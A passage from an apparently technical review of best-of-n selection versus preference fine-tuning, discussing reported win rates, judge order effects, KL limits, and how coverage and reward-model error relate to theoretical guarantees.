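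Hosseini and colleagues provide a newer comparison with an outside judge. On TLDR, Best-of-Nash with 64 candidates roughly matched a version of the same model trained with DPO. In a separate test on HelpSteer2 with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, they fine-tuned on the preference game itself, using the Nash-MD algorithm:

| Method | Wins | Draws | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
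| Untrained model | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 34.2% |
| Fine-tuned with Nash-MD | 14.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-Nash, 64 candidates | 29.0% | 43.0% | 28.0% | 50.5% |

The accompanying text gives slightly different figures for the fine-tuned model. Selection did better, but it used 64 answers for each one it returned. Training made only one pass through the data, and more might have narrowed the gap. Hosseini and colleagues limit their claim to this model size and training budget.

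The judge saw each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed, and had to name a winner each time. The experimenters recorded a draw when the two verdicts disagreed. So in the 42% to 55% of comparisons shown as draws in the table, the verdict depended on which answer came first. Reversing the order prevents this from favouring either method on average, but the draws provide no information about quality.

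These results also don't include KL divergences. Any rule that selects one of 64 draws keeps the output distribution within log 64, or 4.2 nats, of the reference policy. The fine-tuned models have no such limit and could be closer or much further away. The comparison therefore shows which method won more often, but not how each method trades win rate against KL divergence.

### How far the data are from the theorems' assumptions

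Experimenters seldom measure coverage and reward-model error, the quantities that the guarantees depend on. Coverage is easy to calculate for right-or-wrong questions, because the coverage coefficient for the reference policy restricted to correct answers is one divided by the accuracy of a single draw.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's accuracy is 43.7%, which gives a coverage coefficient of about 2.3 for a question of average difficulty. This is far below the values of 100 or more at which the worst cases become severe. Coverage is much worse on the hardest questions, and the average accuracy doesn't show how many of those there are.

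Even with a coverage coefficient of 2.3, the bound on true reward guarantees an improvement over a single draw only if the reward model's root-mean-square error is below about 0.084. A checker that gives yes-or-no verdicts would have to be wrong on fewer than 0.7% of answers. With a checker that accurate and 20 draws, best-of-n would answer such a question correctly at least 98% of the time. The likelihood scores in the experiment brought accuracy to only 59%, so they were probably far less accurate than the bound requires. Best-of-n still raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, although the theorem does not guarantee any improvement with scores that inaccurate.

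The guarantee on win rate is less informative on such tasks, because its pairwise error counts half a mistake whenever two equally good answers get different scores. If a single draw is correct with probability p, two draws are both right or both wrong with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half. A reward model that never gives two answers the same score therefore has a pairwise error of at least 25%, even if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one. The regret bound is then at least one half, which is no better than the guarantee for a single draw. Experiments on GSM8K and MATH can show whether best-of-n works, but they can't test that theorem when the reward model never gives tied scores.

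Anyone who already has a pool like Huang and colleagues', with thousands of marked answers to every question, could test the bound on true reward directly with little extra work. For each question, they could compute the coverage coefficient, the squared error and the full curve of accuracy against n, then check whether the n at which accuracy peaks grows with coverage and shrinks with error, as the bound suggests. Testing the win-rate theorem would require finer grades than right and wrong.
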